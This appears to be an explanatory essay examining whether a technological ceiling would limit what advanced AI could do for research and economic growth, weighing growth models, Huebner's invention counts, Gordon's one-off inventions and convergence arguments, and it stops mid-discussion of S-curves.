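# Would a technological ceiling limit what advanced AI can do for science and the economy?

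## What a technological ceiling is and why it matters for AI forecasts

A technological ceiling is a level of technology beyond which further research adds almost nothing useful. Economists and physicists have long disagreed about whether such a ceiling exists and how far off it is. The dispute now matters for AI forecasts because many of them assume that AI systems will take over research and do far more of it than people can. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) cites an OECD count of fewer than 10 million full-time researchers worldwide, or one or two in every thousand people. If AI multiplied that effort a thousandfold, the world would have the equivalent of up to ten billion researchers, more than the number of people alive. What they could achieve would depend on how much is left to discover.

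Whether a technological ceiling would limit advanced AI depends on headroom, the distance between a technology's current level and its ceiling. Writers express headroom as a multiple or, when it is large, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten.

### A limit, a near limit and a rising cost

Arguments about ceilings tend to conflate three claims, each of which can be true while another is false: that progress has a limit, that the limit is near, and that each step towards it takes more resources than the last.

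The easiest claim to defend is that some limit exists, since the laws of physics cap the performance of any machine. The claim that the limit is near needs separate evidence. In *The future of growth*, Vinding starts from theoretical limits to computation and concludes that exponential growth in technology must end "relatively soon". But technology could reach a limit soon even if that limit is far above its current level. A technology that doubles in performance every two years improves tenfold in less than seven years, so it would improve a trillionfold in about eighty. Faster research would bring that date forward without changing the headroom, which is the amount of improvement still possible. In what follows, a "near" ceiling means one with little headroom.

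Advances can also take increasing effort even if technology has no limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the usual reason, which is that researchers can find each idea only once and tend to find the easy ones early. For example, AI developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data, so they can't get that gain again. *What if we could automate invention?* (Clancy) describes a civilisation climbing a staircase on which every step is a tenfold increase in the energy it can use, and every step takes twice as many inventor-years as the one before. With a constant number of inventors, each step takes twice as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing but never stops.

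Three separate claims about technological ceilings all hold for the electric motor: its efficiency has a limit, the limit is near, and each step toward it costs more. A good industrial motor turns about 90% of the electricity it draws into motion. No motor can exceed 100%, so efficiency can improve by a factor of at most about 1.1. Halving the losses raises efficiency to 95%. Halving them again raises it to 97.5%, which is only half the previous gain and requires better steel, more copper and more design work.

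The same kind of motor drives the compressor in a heat pump, which moves heat into a house. Today's heat pumps deliver about four units of heat for each unit of electricity. When the air outside is 10°C colder than the air inside, the physical limit is about thirty, according to figures from the researcher Anders Sandberg in *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*. Heat pumps could therefore improve by a factor of about seven, and a perfect motor would provide very little of that gain. Improvements still get more expensive, but the limit is not near. Someone who studied only motors would wrongly conclude that heating technology had little room left to improve.

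### Which limit, and on what

Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, distinguishes a physical limit on technology from an economic one. The physical limit is the best performance that the laws of nature allow, which rules out a perpetual motion machine. The economic limit is the point past which improvements are possible but cost more than they are worth. Huebner's example is a coast-to-coast canal across the continental United States. Huebner expects civilisation to reach the economic limit first, and estimated that it was already 85% of the way there in 2005. If that is right, even ten billion researchers could add less than a fifth of what humanity has already found.

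Unlike a physical limit, however, an economic limit can move when costs change. The canal becomes more attractive if digging gets cheaper. Research with too small a market to repay a team of human specialists might repay a team of AI systems that costs a hundredth as much. So an economic limit inferred from a period when only people did research may not hold once machines do it. But cheaper research lowers the cost of designing something, not necessarily the cost of building it, and a better-designed canal would still have to be dug across a continent.

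Ceilings also differ in how much technology they cover. Ceilings on single technologies are common, and growth can continue past them if people switch to another technology. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) lists steam power, electric power, the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and gene editing as successive technologies that might each have limited room for improvement. Within computing, too, a particular approach can reach its limit before the field does. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that even an optimal silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits, and even an optimal neural network may fall far short of the best intelligence obtainable from the same computing power. A stall in chips or neural networks would therefore be weak evidence of a ceiling on computing, and even weaker evidence of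 a ceiling on technology as a whole.

History gives this view limited support. Average income in the United States has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, as one transforming technology followed another (Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026). Income therefore rose roughly twentyfold, which would be unlikely if the technology of 1870 had been close to a ceiling. But none of the later technologies raised the long-run growth rate, and Jones (2026) suggests in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they may have kept growth from slowing. If so, steady growth depended on a supply of great new ideas, and past growth doesn't guarantee that the supply will last.

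### How economists measure technology

Nobody can measure technology directly, so economists usually rely on total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a country's workforce and stock of machines each grow by 1% and its output grows by 2%, the extra 1% is growth in total factor productivity, which economists attribute to better methods.

Total factor productivity is a rough measure of innovation. Jones notes that it also rises when labour and capital move to firms that use them better, even if nothing new is invented. It can also understate innovation, because official American statistics count software and research spending as capital and so subtract part of what innovation contributed. If total factor productivity stayed flat, that would be a reason to suspect a ceiling, but it would not prove that one exists.

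Research productivity is the proportional improvement obtained per unit of research effort. If 100,000 researchers raise a technology's performance by 2% a year, and a generation later the same 2% takes two million, research productivity has fallen by a factor of twenty. Bloom and colleagues found a similar fall for computer chips, where doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. They define an idea as a percentage improvement, and they concede that their paper would be more accurately titled as a question about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Falling research productivity is thus direct evidence that each step takes more research effort, but it does not show how many steps remain.

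### The equation for the growth of ideas

Most of the models behind AI forecasts share one equation, which Charles Jones introduced into growth economics in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Its symbols have the following meanings:

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how much that level rises per unit of time.
- L is research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers, human or artificial.
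- δ (delta) is a constant that converts research effort into progress.
- λ (lambda) captures the stepping-on-toes effect, the extent to which simultaneous researchers duplicate each other. At λ = 1 there is no duplication, and twice the researchers make twice the progress. At λ = 0.5, twice the researchers make only 41% more progress, and a thousand times as many make about 32 times more.
- β (beta) captures the fishing-out effect, or how fast further proportional gains become harder to find as technology advances. With L fixed, every doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, so that growth halves if β is 1 and drops to an eighth if β is 3.

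Jones puts β at about 3 for the American economy, if λ is 1, and at about 0.2 for computer chips. Chips improved quickly for decades partly because each gain made the next only slightly harder to find.

With these numbers the thousandfold question has a worked answer. Suppose that technology now grows by 1% a year, that β is 3 and λ is 1, and that research effort either stays at today's level or jumps a thousandfold and stays there. Solving the equation gives these waiting times:

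| Level of technology, relative to today | Years at today's research effort | Years at a thousand times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 233 | 0.23 (about 12 weeks) |
| 10 times | 33,300 | 33 |
| 100 times | 33 million | 33,000 |

The waits in the left-hand column are longer than any in the historical record because actual research effort has kept growing. In the right-hand column, a thousandfold increase in effort produces a few months of very fast progress, followed by a long slowdown in which the second factor of ten takes about a thousand times as long as the first. Every wait is still finite, because the equation has diminishing returns but no ceiling. As long as research continues, A eventually passes any given level.

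Because the formula has no ceiling and doesn't account for the size of atoms, it can give impossible results for chips. If β is 0.2 and chip density starts out growing 35% a year, as it did from 1971 to 2010, a thousandfold increase in research would make chips nearly two billion times denser within a year. A chip would then have more transistors than its surface has atoms.

Ord notes that diminishing returns of this form cannot by themselves halt progress, but regards this as a by-product of a simple equation rather than a finding about the world. A ceiling has to be added to the model separately. One way is to impose a hard cap on the level of technology. Clancy observes that the model then runs exactly as before until it reaches "the end of science", and then stops. The other way, which Ord uses, is to add a damping term that starts small and grows as technology advances, so that technology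 follows an S-curve. In the simplest version, growth at 1% of the ceiling is 99% as fast as it would be without one. At half the ceiling it is half as fast, and at 90% it is a tenth as fast. With either method, a distant ceiling has almost no effect on today's growth rates, so steady progress now is poor evidence that no ceiling exists.

### What AI forecasts predict and what a ceiling would change

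Forecasts of research automation estimate when AI systems will take over research work from people. For example, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives dates for the full automation of coding and for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for automating coding moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and the group shortened its timelines slightly again later that year.

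Takeoff forecasts deal with the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model AI systems that improve AI software. In a summary of the paper, the research organisation Forethought gives a probability of about 60% that this process would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. The model's main inputs include the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to further research, and the headroom, meaning the distance to the limits of software.

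A ceiling could change when acceleration starts, how fast it gets and how far it goes. The kind of ceiling that matters differs from case to case.

The start depends on AI becoming good enough to do research. A ceiling on technology in general would have little effect on that unless it were very low. A ceiling on what current methods of building AI can achieve could matter a great deal if it were below the ability that research requires. Ord mentions gaps in training data as one possible cause of such a ceiling, since much of what experts know has never been written down.

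Speed depends on whether each round of improvement is enough to sustain the next, which in the standard equation requires λ divided by β to exceed 1. Tadepalli used a more detailed model of how AI takes over research tasks and found self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. The formal test for this acceleration is based on what happens as technology grows without bound, so the 49% figure assumes that no ceiling intervenes. A nearby ceiling would lower the returns to research from the start, while a distant one would barely affect the early acceleration.

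Slow growth can also have causes other than a technological ceiling. Ord expects that the time AI needs to design and train a successor cannot fall to zero, which limits the pace of improvement at any level of technology. Conversable Economist expects AI to have only a modest effect on economic growth for a decade or two because work that AI cannot do will hold back the rest. That forecast would hold even if there were endless ideas left to discover.

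Headroom matters most directly for how far acceleration can go. Ord finds it plausible that progress will speed up as AI takes over research, settle into rapid exponential growth at machine speed, and flatten into a plateau as it nears the ceiling. How high that plateau would be is an open question. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the headroom in software at about 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If the true figure were one order of magnitude, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would end after a tenfold gain, no matter how fast it began.

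## The argument that most useful technology has already been found

A ceiling near enough to blunt the effect of advanced AI would mean that researchers have already found most of what is useful. In full, the argument for that view has four premises:

1. The stock of useful technologies, or at least their total value, is finite.
2. People have already collected most of that value.
3. They will collect most of the rest before AI can automate research.
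4. AI cannot enlarge the stock.

If all four are true, AI's effect on science and the economy will be modest.

Different writers defend different parts of this argument. Huebner claims most plainly that most of the value is gone, estimating that civilisation was 85% of the way to its economic limit in 2005. The economist Robert Gordon makes a narrower claim in *Is US economic growth over?* (2012), that many of the most valuable improvements could happen only once. Magnus Vinding argues that growth must end and probably won't accelerate sharply, but still expects considerable room for growth in absolute terms. Willems comes nearest to the claim about timing in the essay *Beyond the Plateau* (October 2025), suspecting that progress will flatten out before AI reaches runaway self-improvement. Sam Harsimony argues in *Breakthroughs rare and decreasing* that every field settles on a best way of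 doing things, which AI would help people reach sooner but would not change, though the essay also says that "there's still so much room for improvement".

Even if most useful technology has already been found, the rest could still support rapid growth. If people have already gained half of the value that technology can provide, AI could still double the total. Doubling it in ten years would mean growth of about 7% a year, more than three times the long-run American rate. The table repeats the calculation for other shares, assuming that AI delivers all the remaining value within a decade.

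| Share of the value already collected | Headroom | Annual growth if AI supplies the rest in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.01 times | 0.1% |
| 85% | 1.18 times | 1.6% |
| 50% | 2 times | 7% |
| 10% | 10 times | 26% |
| 1% | 100 times | 58% |

AI's effect will therefore be modest only if the share is roughly 85% or more, or if something other than a shortage of ideas slows AI down. Many sceptics rely on the second possibility alone. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that AI will need many complementary innovations before it makes industries more productive, and The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points to unsolved technical problems and social and economic hurdles.

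### A finite stock

Willems concedes that the number of possible discoveries is infinite but says that the meaningful ones are limited. This position is coherent because an endless list of ideas can have a finite total value. If the best remaining idea is worth one unit and each later idea is worth half as much as the one before it, the total never exceeds two units.

Willems's example of a discovery with little practical value was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Engineers had long built systems that assume the hypothesis is true, so he expected a proof to change little.

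Vinding gives physical grounds for a limit in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* and a companion essay. One argument, from the economist Robin Hanson, is that if the world economy kept doubling every 15 years for 3,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support an economy equal to that of one person at today's standard of living. Growth at present rates must therefore stop well before then.

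The best reply is to accept that useful technology is finite and ask how far away the limit is. Hanson's calculation allows for around 200 more doublings. Vinding also quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd, who estimated that ordinary computers fall forty orders of magnitude short of the best that a kilogram of matter could do. Economic limits will take effect long before either figure is reached, but calculations proving that useful technology is finite don't support the idea that nearly all of it has been found.

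### Gordon's inventions that could happen only once

Gordon's history of the United States is the best place to look for evidence that most of technology's value has already been found. Gordon divides modern growth into three industrial revolutions. The first brought steam engines, cotton spinning and railways. The second, between 1870 and 1900, brought electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water, and took a hundred years to spread through the economy. The third brought computers and the internet.

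Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by 2.3% a year for 81 years, from 1891 to 1972, a period of fast growth attributed to the second industrial revolution. Growth then slowed to 1.4% a year until 1996. The third revolution, in computers and the internet, raised growth to 2.5% a year, but only for eight years, and from 2004 to 2012 it averaged 1.3%.

Gordon's explanation is that the great improvements could happen only once. An American farmer's wife in 1885 walked 148 miles a year carrying water, a chore that can't be eliminated again once a house has a tap. Rooms that were freezing in winter and stifling in summer are now 22°C year-round. The United States went from 75% rural to 80% urban. deBoer's *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring* adds the example of deaths in childbirth, which fell by 99% between 1900 and 1970.

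Gordon illustrates the point by asking audiences to choose between two options. They can keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, or they can have everything invented in the following decade but give up the plumbing. Nearly everyone keeps the plumbing. But the choice compares ten years of consumer gadgets with one of the best inventions of a whole century, so the answers are better evidence of how much toilets are worth than of what inventors will do next.

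The one-off improvements also stopped for different reasons. Room temperature settled at a level people find comfortable. The urban share can't go above 100%, and a death rate can't go below zero. Vinding's example, the speed of long-distance messages, reached the speed of light. No amount of research will repeat any of these gains. Airliners, however, could fly faster and don't because of the fuel it would take, which is an economic limit that could change.

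In the same paper, Gordon warns against predicting that innovation will end and lists forecasts that were badly wrong, including an 1876 Western Union memo that dismissed the telephone. Gordon calls his scenario, in which American growth falls to 0.2% a year by 2100, a "provocative fantasy". Part of that fall comes from an ageing population, stalled education, inequality and debt, which would slow growth however many ideas remained to be found.

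The stone axe is the best answer to the claim that most useful technology has already been found. Toolmakers refined it over thousands of years, until there was almost nothing left to gain from improving it. A survey of Stone Age technology would have found mature products everywhere, but it could not have included metal, engines or medicine because they didn't exist yet. Someone living 2,000 years ago could likewise have said, correctly, that farming, cities and trade were unrepeatable, and wrongly concluded that growth was over.

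Vinding rejects the comparison with ancient innovations such as the axe because none of them ran into an absolute limit as messaging did, and because they weren't followed by decades of falling growth. Both differences are real, and the second is evidence of a slowdown. But neither a list of technologies that have reached their limits nor the example of the axe can settle how much is left to find. The axe shows only that successors have turned up before. In *Scientific stagnation*, Gwern takes diminishing returns seriously as a reason explosive AI progress might never happen, but notes that full AI could start its own S-curve, which would flatten only in a very different world.

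Gordon extends the one-off view to AI. "It's not going to be a revolution," Gordon told Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). Gordon has also bet $400 against Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford. According to McAfee's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (2026), Brynjolfsson wins if American productivity outside farming and government grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. The same measure grew by 1.1% a year in the 2010s.

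Brynjolfsson was ahead in his bet with Gordon in March 2025. The following February, Fortune (2026) reported that Brynjolfsson thought the AI take-off was finally visible in the data, while Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of it. McAfee, a friend and co-author of Brynjolfsson, expects Gordon to lose.

The bet is a poor test of whether there is a technological ceiling. Productivity grew by 2.3% a year, on a slightly broader measure, during the century that Gordon regards as unrepeatable, so he could lose the bet with growth of 1.9% and still be right that the century was special. Brynjolfsson could lose even without a ceiling if firms take until the 2030s to reorganise around AI.

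### Vinding's two models of growth

Vinding also has low expectations of AI, but for a different reason, which rests on a contrast between two models of what drives progress. In the first, human thinking is by far the main bottleneck, so the economy could double in months or weeks once AI outperforms people at enough kinds of thinking. In the second, thinking is one bottleneck among many, along with factories, instruments, energy and materials, so growth would stay close to its existing trend even if AI surpassed people at every kind of thinking. Vinding finds the second model more plausible.

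Part of the case is historical. Human brains are no bigger than they were 20,000 years ago, when some groups had brains 15 to 20% larger than today's average. Culture and tools changed instead, and people have long used the best existing tools to make the next ones. Computers have beaten people at arithmetic since about 1950. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, points out that engineers in almost every field now depend on calculations that no human could do.

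Vinding argues that if thinking were the main bottleneck, growth should have sped up as computers did more of the thinking. Instead, growth in the world economy fell from above 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. The economy doubled roughly three times after 1960, but was growing more slowly at the end of that period than at the start. By Vinding's reading of the historical estimates, growth had sped up over every earlier run of three doublings.

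Vinding also notes that many machines already run so close to their maximum efficiency that their efficiency can't increase even tenfold. Like Gordon, Vinding thinks growth peaked in the middle of the twentieth century because so many kinds of tool were improving at once. When some of them stop improving, they hold back the rest. Vinding calls these observations fairly compelling in combination, though each is weak on its own.

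The decline in world output growth is weaker evidence for this argument than it looks, because output grows faster when population does, and population growth has slowed since the 1960s. Vinding accepts that this explains part of the decline but not all of it. Gordon's figures for American output per hour, which adjust for population, still show a slowdown.

A bigger problem is that decades of superhuman arithmetic are a poor guide to what happens when AI can do all the thinking. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on calculation and ten on deciding what to try and what the results mean. Instant calculation would cut the project to ten days, and faster computers couldn't shorten it further. An AI that could also do the deciding would remove the last ten. So even if thinking is the main bottleneck, growth could stay slow until AI takes over the remaining tasks.

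Vinding considers a version of this reply in which planning or coding is the skill that matters, and answers that making better hardware depends largely on the hardware already in use. For example, if a project has ten days left and seven of them are spent waiting for a machine to etch a chip, better thinking can save at most three days.

A bottleneck slows progress without limiting how far it can eventually go, so it is not a ceiling. In discussing the two models, Vinding imagines the number of robots growing by 12% a year, roughly the recent rate for robots in use. Within 20 years, factories would be making more robots in a single year than had been made in all of history before the period began. Vinding counts this as a future without an explosion, though few people would call the growth modest.

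### Whether the stock could run out before AI arrives

Willems worries that progress will plateau before it produces the runaway AI that might have taken it further. AI systems are already doing a growing share of research in late 2026, so there is little time left for a plateau to come first.

If people working alone improved technology by 2% a year for another ten years, they would raise it by 22%. That would be most of the remaining improvement only if the total left were less than 44%, in which case people would already have collected more than 69% of the value. The timing can therefore matter only if most of the value is already gone, so the argument still depends on that claim. Willems doesn't estimate how much is gone, and expects good augmented-reality glasses, and probably treatments for a broad range of autoimmune diseases, before the plateau.

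### The convergence argument

Harsimony argues that most invention consists of trying things and keeping what succeeds, and that theory often comes later. Engineers were running steam engines before physicists had worked out thermodynamics. Because trials take time and materials, a data centre full of AIs as capable as Nobel laureates would spend most of its time waiting for results, except in mathematics.

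Each trial also uses resources that could have gone to another field, and returns within a field diminish, so eventually it isn't worth searching at all. Harsimony regards this as a stronger claim than the familiar one about low-hanging fruit, because people stop searching while discoveries remain. Inventors then move to another problem, and society settles on particular methods. Bakers, brewers and cheesemakers still use techniques that their predecessors centuries ago would recognise. For the foreseeable future, Harsimony expects no better way to make fertiliser than the Haber–Bosch process, which makes ammonia using nitrogen from the air.

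In replies to readers, Harsimony applied this argument to AI, saying that automated research changes how fast people converge on the best methods but not which methods are best, unless something fundamental about people's circumstances changes.

Speed matters more than that wording suggests, because reaching in 20 years what would otherwise take 200 would be an enormous change for the people living through it. The need for trials may not set a fixed pace either. Evolution produced eyes and wings by blind trial and error on a vast scale, but human engineers need far fewer attempts because they can rule out most designs in advance. There may be a limit to how much anyone can invent from one experiment, but nothing suggests that people are close to it.

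The best methods that people converge on could be very different from today's. Harsimony expects the world that people are converging towards to be "wildly different from our own". A later post by Harsimony that lists doubtful technologies, *Tech I'm skeptical of and why*, still gives $100 a kilogram as the lowest likely price for reaching orbit. The price on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket is nearly $2,000, almost twenty times as high.

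The exception for changed circumstances is the weakest point in the claim that AI can't enlarge the stock of useful technology, because cheap research and labour would be such a change. Suppose a treatment for a rare disease would be worth $50 million to its patients but would cost $100 million to develop, with $80 million going to researchers' time and $20 million to materials and trials. No sensible company would start. If AI did the researchers' work for $1 million, the total would drop to $21 million and the treatment would be worth developing.

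A treatment worth only $10 million would still not be worth developing because of the cost of trials. Robots that made laboratory work cheaper could change that, but they would not shorten the months it takes to see whether a patient recovers. A footnote in Harsimony's essay gives a similar real case. Chemists know many ways of making titanium, but most of them cost too much to compete with the current one.

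The four premises thus rely on two meanings of "useful technology", because no single meaning makes it plausible both that people have already collected most of it and that AI can't add to it. If the term means everything that physics allows and somebody would want, AI can't add to it, but nobody has shown that people have collected most of it. People may well have collected most of it if the term means everything worth developing at today's costs, but then AI can add more by lowering those costs.

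### Four hard cases

Harsimony's favourite examples of finished products are the cup, the chair and the pen. A cup holds liquid, lasts for years and costs very little. Manufacturers still make small changes, such as switching to plastic, but free cups would save a household only a few dollars a year. The argument is correct about cups, but few people would have listed better cups among their hopes for advanced AI.

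Gordon's claim is harder to dispute for the passenger jet, because it is correct if progress is measured in hours saved. American trains ran between cities at 25 miles an hour in 1870, so a journey of 3,000 miles took 120 hours of running time. A Boeing 707 in 1958 flew at 550 miles an hour and needed about five and a half hours. Even instantaneous travel would save only those last few hours, so travellers already have 95% of the possible saving.

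The answer is less clear when measured in money, because people will pay more to save an hour as they grow richer. Harsimony doubts there is much demand for flights at more than three times the speed of sound. In *A response to splitting infinity*, a reply to the list of doubtful technologies, donald532703 says demand depends on what rich people will pay for a quick journey. They disagree about fares and fuel, which cheaper energy could change, but nothing could save more than the remaining 5% of the hours.

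Atom-by-atom manufacturing would use tiny machines to put atoms or molecules in place. Harsimony thinks these machines are infeasible in hot or harsh conditions and unnecessary in mild ones, where proteins already do this. An ordinary factory also handles vast numbers of atoms at once, so it would make a car more cheaply than these machines would.

In reply, donald532703 argues that today's products suit today's factories because engineers designed them that way. Proteins are what evolution happened to produce, and they can't make diamond fibres. The reply's best example is the potato, which is cheap because it grows from molecular machinery that gathers material from its surroundings and copies itself. Designing such machinery for other products would be difficult, but people would have to do it only once.

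A potato shows that self-copying molecular machinery can be cheap, but not that anyone can redesign that machinery to make an engine. Neither side offers a design or a cost estimate. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* says almost nobody is thinking about what a superintelligence could physically build, or how quickly. Until somebody does, atomic manufacturing can't count as room for further progress, nor can its absence from today's factories count as evidence of a ceiling.

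Reversing ageing is the case with the most at stake. American life expectancy rose from 45 years in 1870 to 79 when Gordon was writing, and it rose three times as fast in the first half of the twentieth century as in the second. Much of the early gain came from clean water and safe milk, which saved infants, and it fits the one-off pattern because it can't be repeated. A treatment that reversed ageing would extend lives in a different way, which medicine has hardly begun to use.

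Willems suggests that the human body may never overcome entropy, the tendency of ordered things to fall into disorder, but leaves open whether the obstacle is physics or technology. Physics alone doesn't rule out repair, because the law that disorder must increase applies to an isolated system, and a body takes in food and gives off heat. So there could be much room to extend human life, but Harsimony's point about waiting for results applies here too, since a trial that measures whether a treatment lengthens human life takes many years, however many AI researchers design it.

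## Estimating the ceiling from the history of invention

Huebner is unusual in putting a number on the claim that people have already found most useful technology, which makes the claim easier to judge. He estimates that technology has reached 85% of its economic limit. To get this figure, he counted past inventions, fitted a curve to the count, and treated the area under the curve as everything that people will ever invent.

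### From a list of events to 85%

Huebner took the inventions from *The History of Science and Technology*, a reference book by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans that lists 8,583 important events, 7,198 of them since the Dark Ages. He divided the number of events in each year by world population to get a rate of innovation, in events per year per billion people. The rate rose until the nineteenth century and fell through the twentieth. According to *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005), an article in New Scientist, it was by then about seven, the same as in 1600.

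Huebner reasoned that if technology had no limit, each invention would give people more to build on, so the rate per person would grow exponentially. If there were a limit, the rate would start near zero, peak when people had found half of what there was to find, and sink back towards zero. That is a bell curve, and the data look more like a bell than an exponential. The fitted formula, where r is the rate, P is world population in billions and t is the year, is:

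r = 15.11 × P^0.3078 × exp(−0.00001732 × [P^0.3078 × (t − 1832)]²)

With a constant population this would be an ordinary bell curve centred on 1832. A growing population makes the bell taller and narrower, which moves the peak to 1873.

Multiplying r by P gives the number of important events per year worldwide. Adding these up over all past and future years gives the economic limit. With Huebner's constants, the total is about 8,500 events. Roughly 7,200 of them had happened by 2004, which gives the 85% figure. The other 1,300 arrive at a slowing pace, and the world reaches 90% of the limit in 2018 and 95% in 2038. This method measures technology by counting events equally, so each of the 37 space shuttle missions listed in the book adds as much as the transistor.

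### Dividing by the world's population

The decline comes from dividing by population. In the fitted formula, the number of important events worldwide rose from about 21 a year in 1873 to 41 around 1980, and was still 34 in 2004. Huebner expected that in 2024 the rate per person would fall below the highest level of the Dark Ages, but the formula still gives 23 events for that year, slightly more than in 1873.

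Much of the population growth was in poor countries, where few people had the chance to do research. A million more subsistence farmers lower the rate of innovation per person without making invention any harder. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, therefore read the result as a fall in the share of the world's people who innovate.

Huebner argues that dividing by measures other than population would make the decline steeper. World income per head grew 9.6-fold during the twentieth century while population grew 3.8-fold, so events divided by income per head fell faster than events divided by population. Dividing by spending on education would probably give a similar result. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that each invention takes more effort than it used to, though economists test that claim more directly by measuring research productivity.

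### Who chooses the important events

Ray Kurzweil, who predicts exponential progress, told Adler that the list of events was arbitrary. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler suggested tracking capabilities instead, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation. John Smart of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a think tank, thought the list missed progress hidden inside products, such as the computation that goes into designing and building a modern car. Huebner replied that an innovation that chroniclers of technology don't notice is probably minor.

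Other lists give Huebner some support. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?*, a researcher named Woodley compared Huebner's series with two others in 2012. It had a correlation of 0.865 with one based on Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment* and 0.853 with one based on Isaac Asimov's chronology of science. Huebner's decline therefore doesn't depend on a single reference book. But Murray's survey stops at 1950, so it can't confirm a decline since then, and writers of such books may all tend to undervalue recent work.

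That tendency arises because an invention's importance can take decades to become clear. *A reconstruction of the time series of global technology* (Paradiso, 2023) gives the example of the transistor, which was invented in 1947 but not widely used until many years later. The paper extends a list that the historian Samuel Lilley published in 1948, and reports that Lilley overlooked several important inventions from the last years his list covered. A book published in 2004 could easily have missed important inventions from the 1990s in the same way, but this would not explain a decline that began in the 1870s.

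Bunch and Hellemans were also among Paradiso's main sources, but Paradiso's list shows no decline in recent decades. It has 26 major inventions for the 1960s, 25 for the 1970s, 37 for the 1980s and 45 for the 1990s. The increase from the 1960s to the 1990s is about 73%, almost exactly the growth in world population, so the rate per person was flat. Huebner's formula gives a fall of about 40% in that rate over the same period. Paradiso's numbers are small and depend on one economist's judgement of what mattered, so they can't prove that invention kept pace, but they do show a different trend from Huebner's despite the shared source.

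### Counting patents instead

Huebner's other measure is the number of patents issued each year to US residents, divided by the US population. Nobody has to judge which patents are important, and using one rich country avoids counting people who had no chance to invent. This rate peaked in 1916, 43 years after the other one.

The rate then recovered, which doesn't fit a bell curve. Bailey's *Creative Accounting* (2005) describes a fall to half the peak by 1985 and a rise to 75% of it by 1999, where Huebner's data end. Smart added newer figures and found the rate was back to 95% of the peak. Brookings' *Patenting Prosperity* (2016) also describes patents per person as increasing.

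Changes in patent law affect how many patents people obtain, so the recovery is weak evidence that invention itself recovered, and the earlier fall is weak evidence of a limit. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues built indices of technology for 1840 to 2010 that follow successive waves of innovation and are strong predictors of productivity. Because innovation has come in waves, a decline after any one peak gives little reason to think that a final limit is near.

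### Reading a limit from a bell curve

Huebner considers two possibilities for the rate of invention per person, exponential growth or a bell curve that ends at a limit. A falling rate rules out exponential growth but doesn't establish that there is a limit, because inventions can get steadily harder to find without ever running out. If the world kept producing 34 important events a year, as it did in 2004, the rate per person would keep falling as population grew, but the total would pass the supposed limit of 8,500 events in about 2042 and keep rising.

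Huebner's data provide little information about the limit. Huebner also fitted an exponential curve, which has no limit, to the level of technology between 1453 and 1873. The curve grows by 0.7% a year and, extended to 2004, reaches 90% of Huebner's limit, while the bell-curve model reaches 85%. Even after being projected forward 131 years, the model with no limit is within about 6% of the one that has nearly reached its limit.

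A deeper problem is that the formula doesn't describe a fixed stock of inventions. For a constant population, the total number of events it allows is proportional to the number of people, at about 6,400 for one billion and 12,900 for two billion. If inventions were a limited stock, the second billion people would find the same ones sooner. The bell is also centred on a calendar date, regardless of how much people have found by then. Putting ten times as many people into the formula for 2004 cuts the output from 34 events a year to about five. So the formula is no use for predicting what a vast number of AI researchers would achieve.

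Huebner also suggests that the rate of invention may be declining because people are approaching the limits of the human brain rather than the limits of technology, since they now receive far more information than they can process. The paper lists artificial intelligence among the inventions that might raise the rate again. If this explanation is right, people have invented 85% of what they could with their present brains, and AI could find a great deal more.

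Neither the list of events nor the patents can distinguish between the two explanations, because both record what human brains invented. Huebner told Adler that technology grows like a tree and that people have probably found most of its major branches, but he described this as a feeling.

### Why early growth hides the limit

Bell curves and S-curves are two views of the same process. If the rate of invention follows a bell curve, the running total follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. In the commonest version, the logistic curve, growth at any moment is:

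dy/dt = k × y × (1 − y/L)

Here y is the current level, k is the initial growth rate and L is the limit. The term in brackets is the simplest form of the damping that Ord adds to the growth equation, and it barely slows growth while y is far below L.

For example, imagine two technologies that both start at level 1 and at first double about every ten years. One has a limit of 100 and the other a limit of 1,000.

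| Year | Level if the limit is 100 | Level if the limit is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 40 | 13.9 | 15.8 |
| 60 | 39 | 60 |
| 100 | 91 | 506 |
| 150 | 99.7 | 970 |

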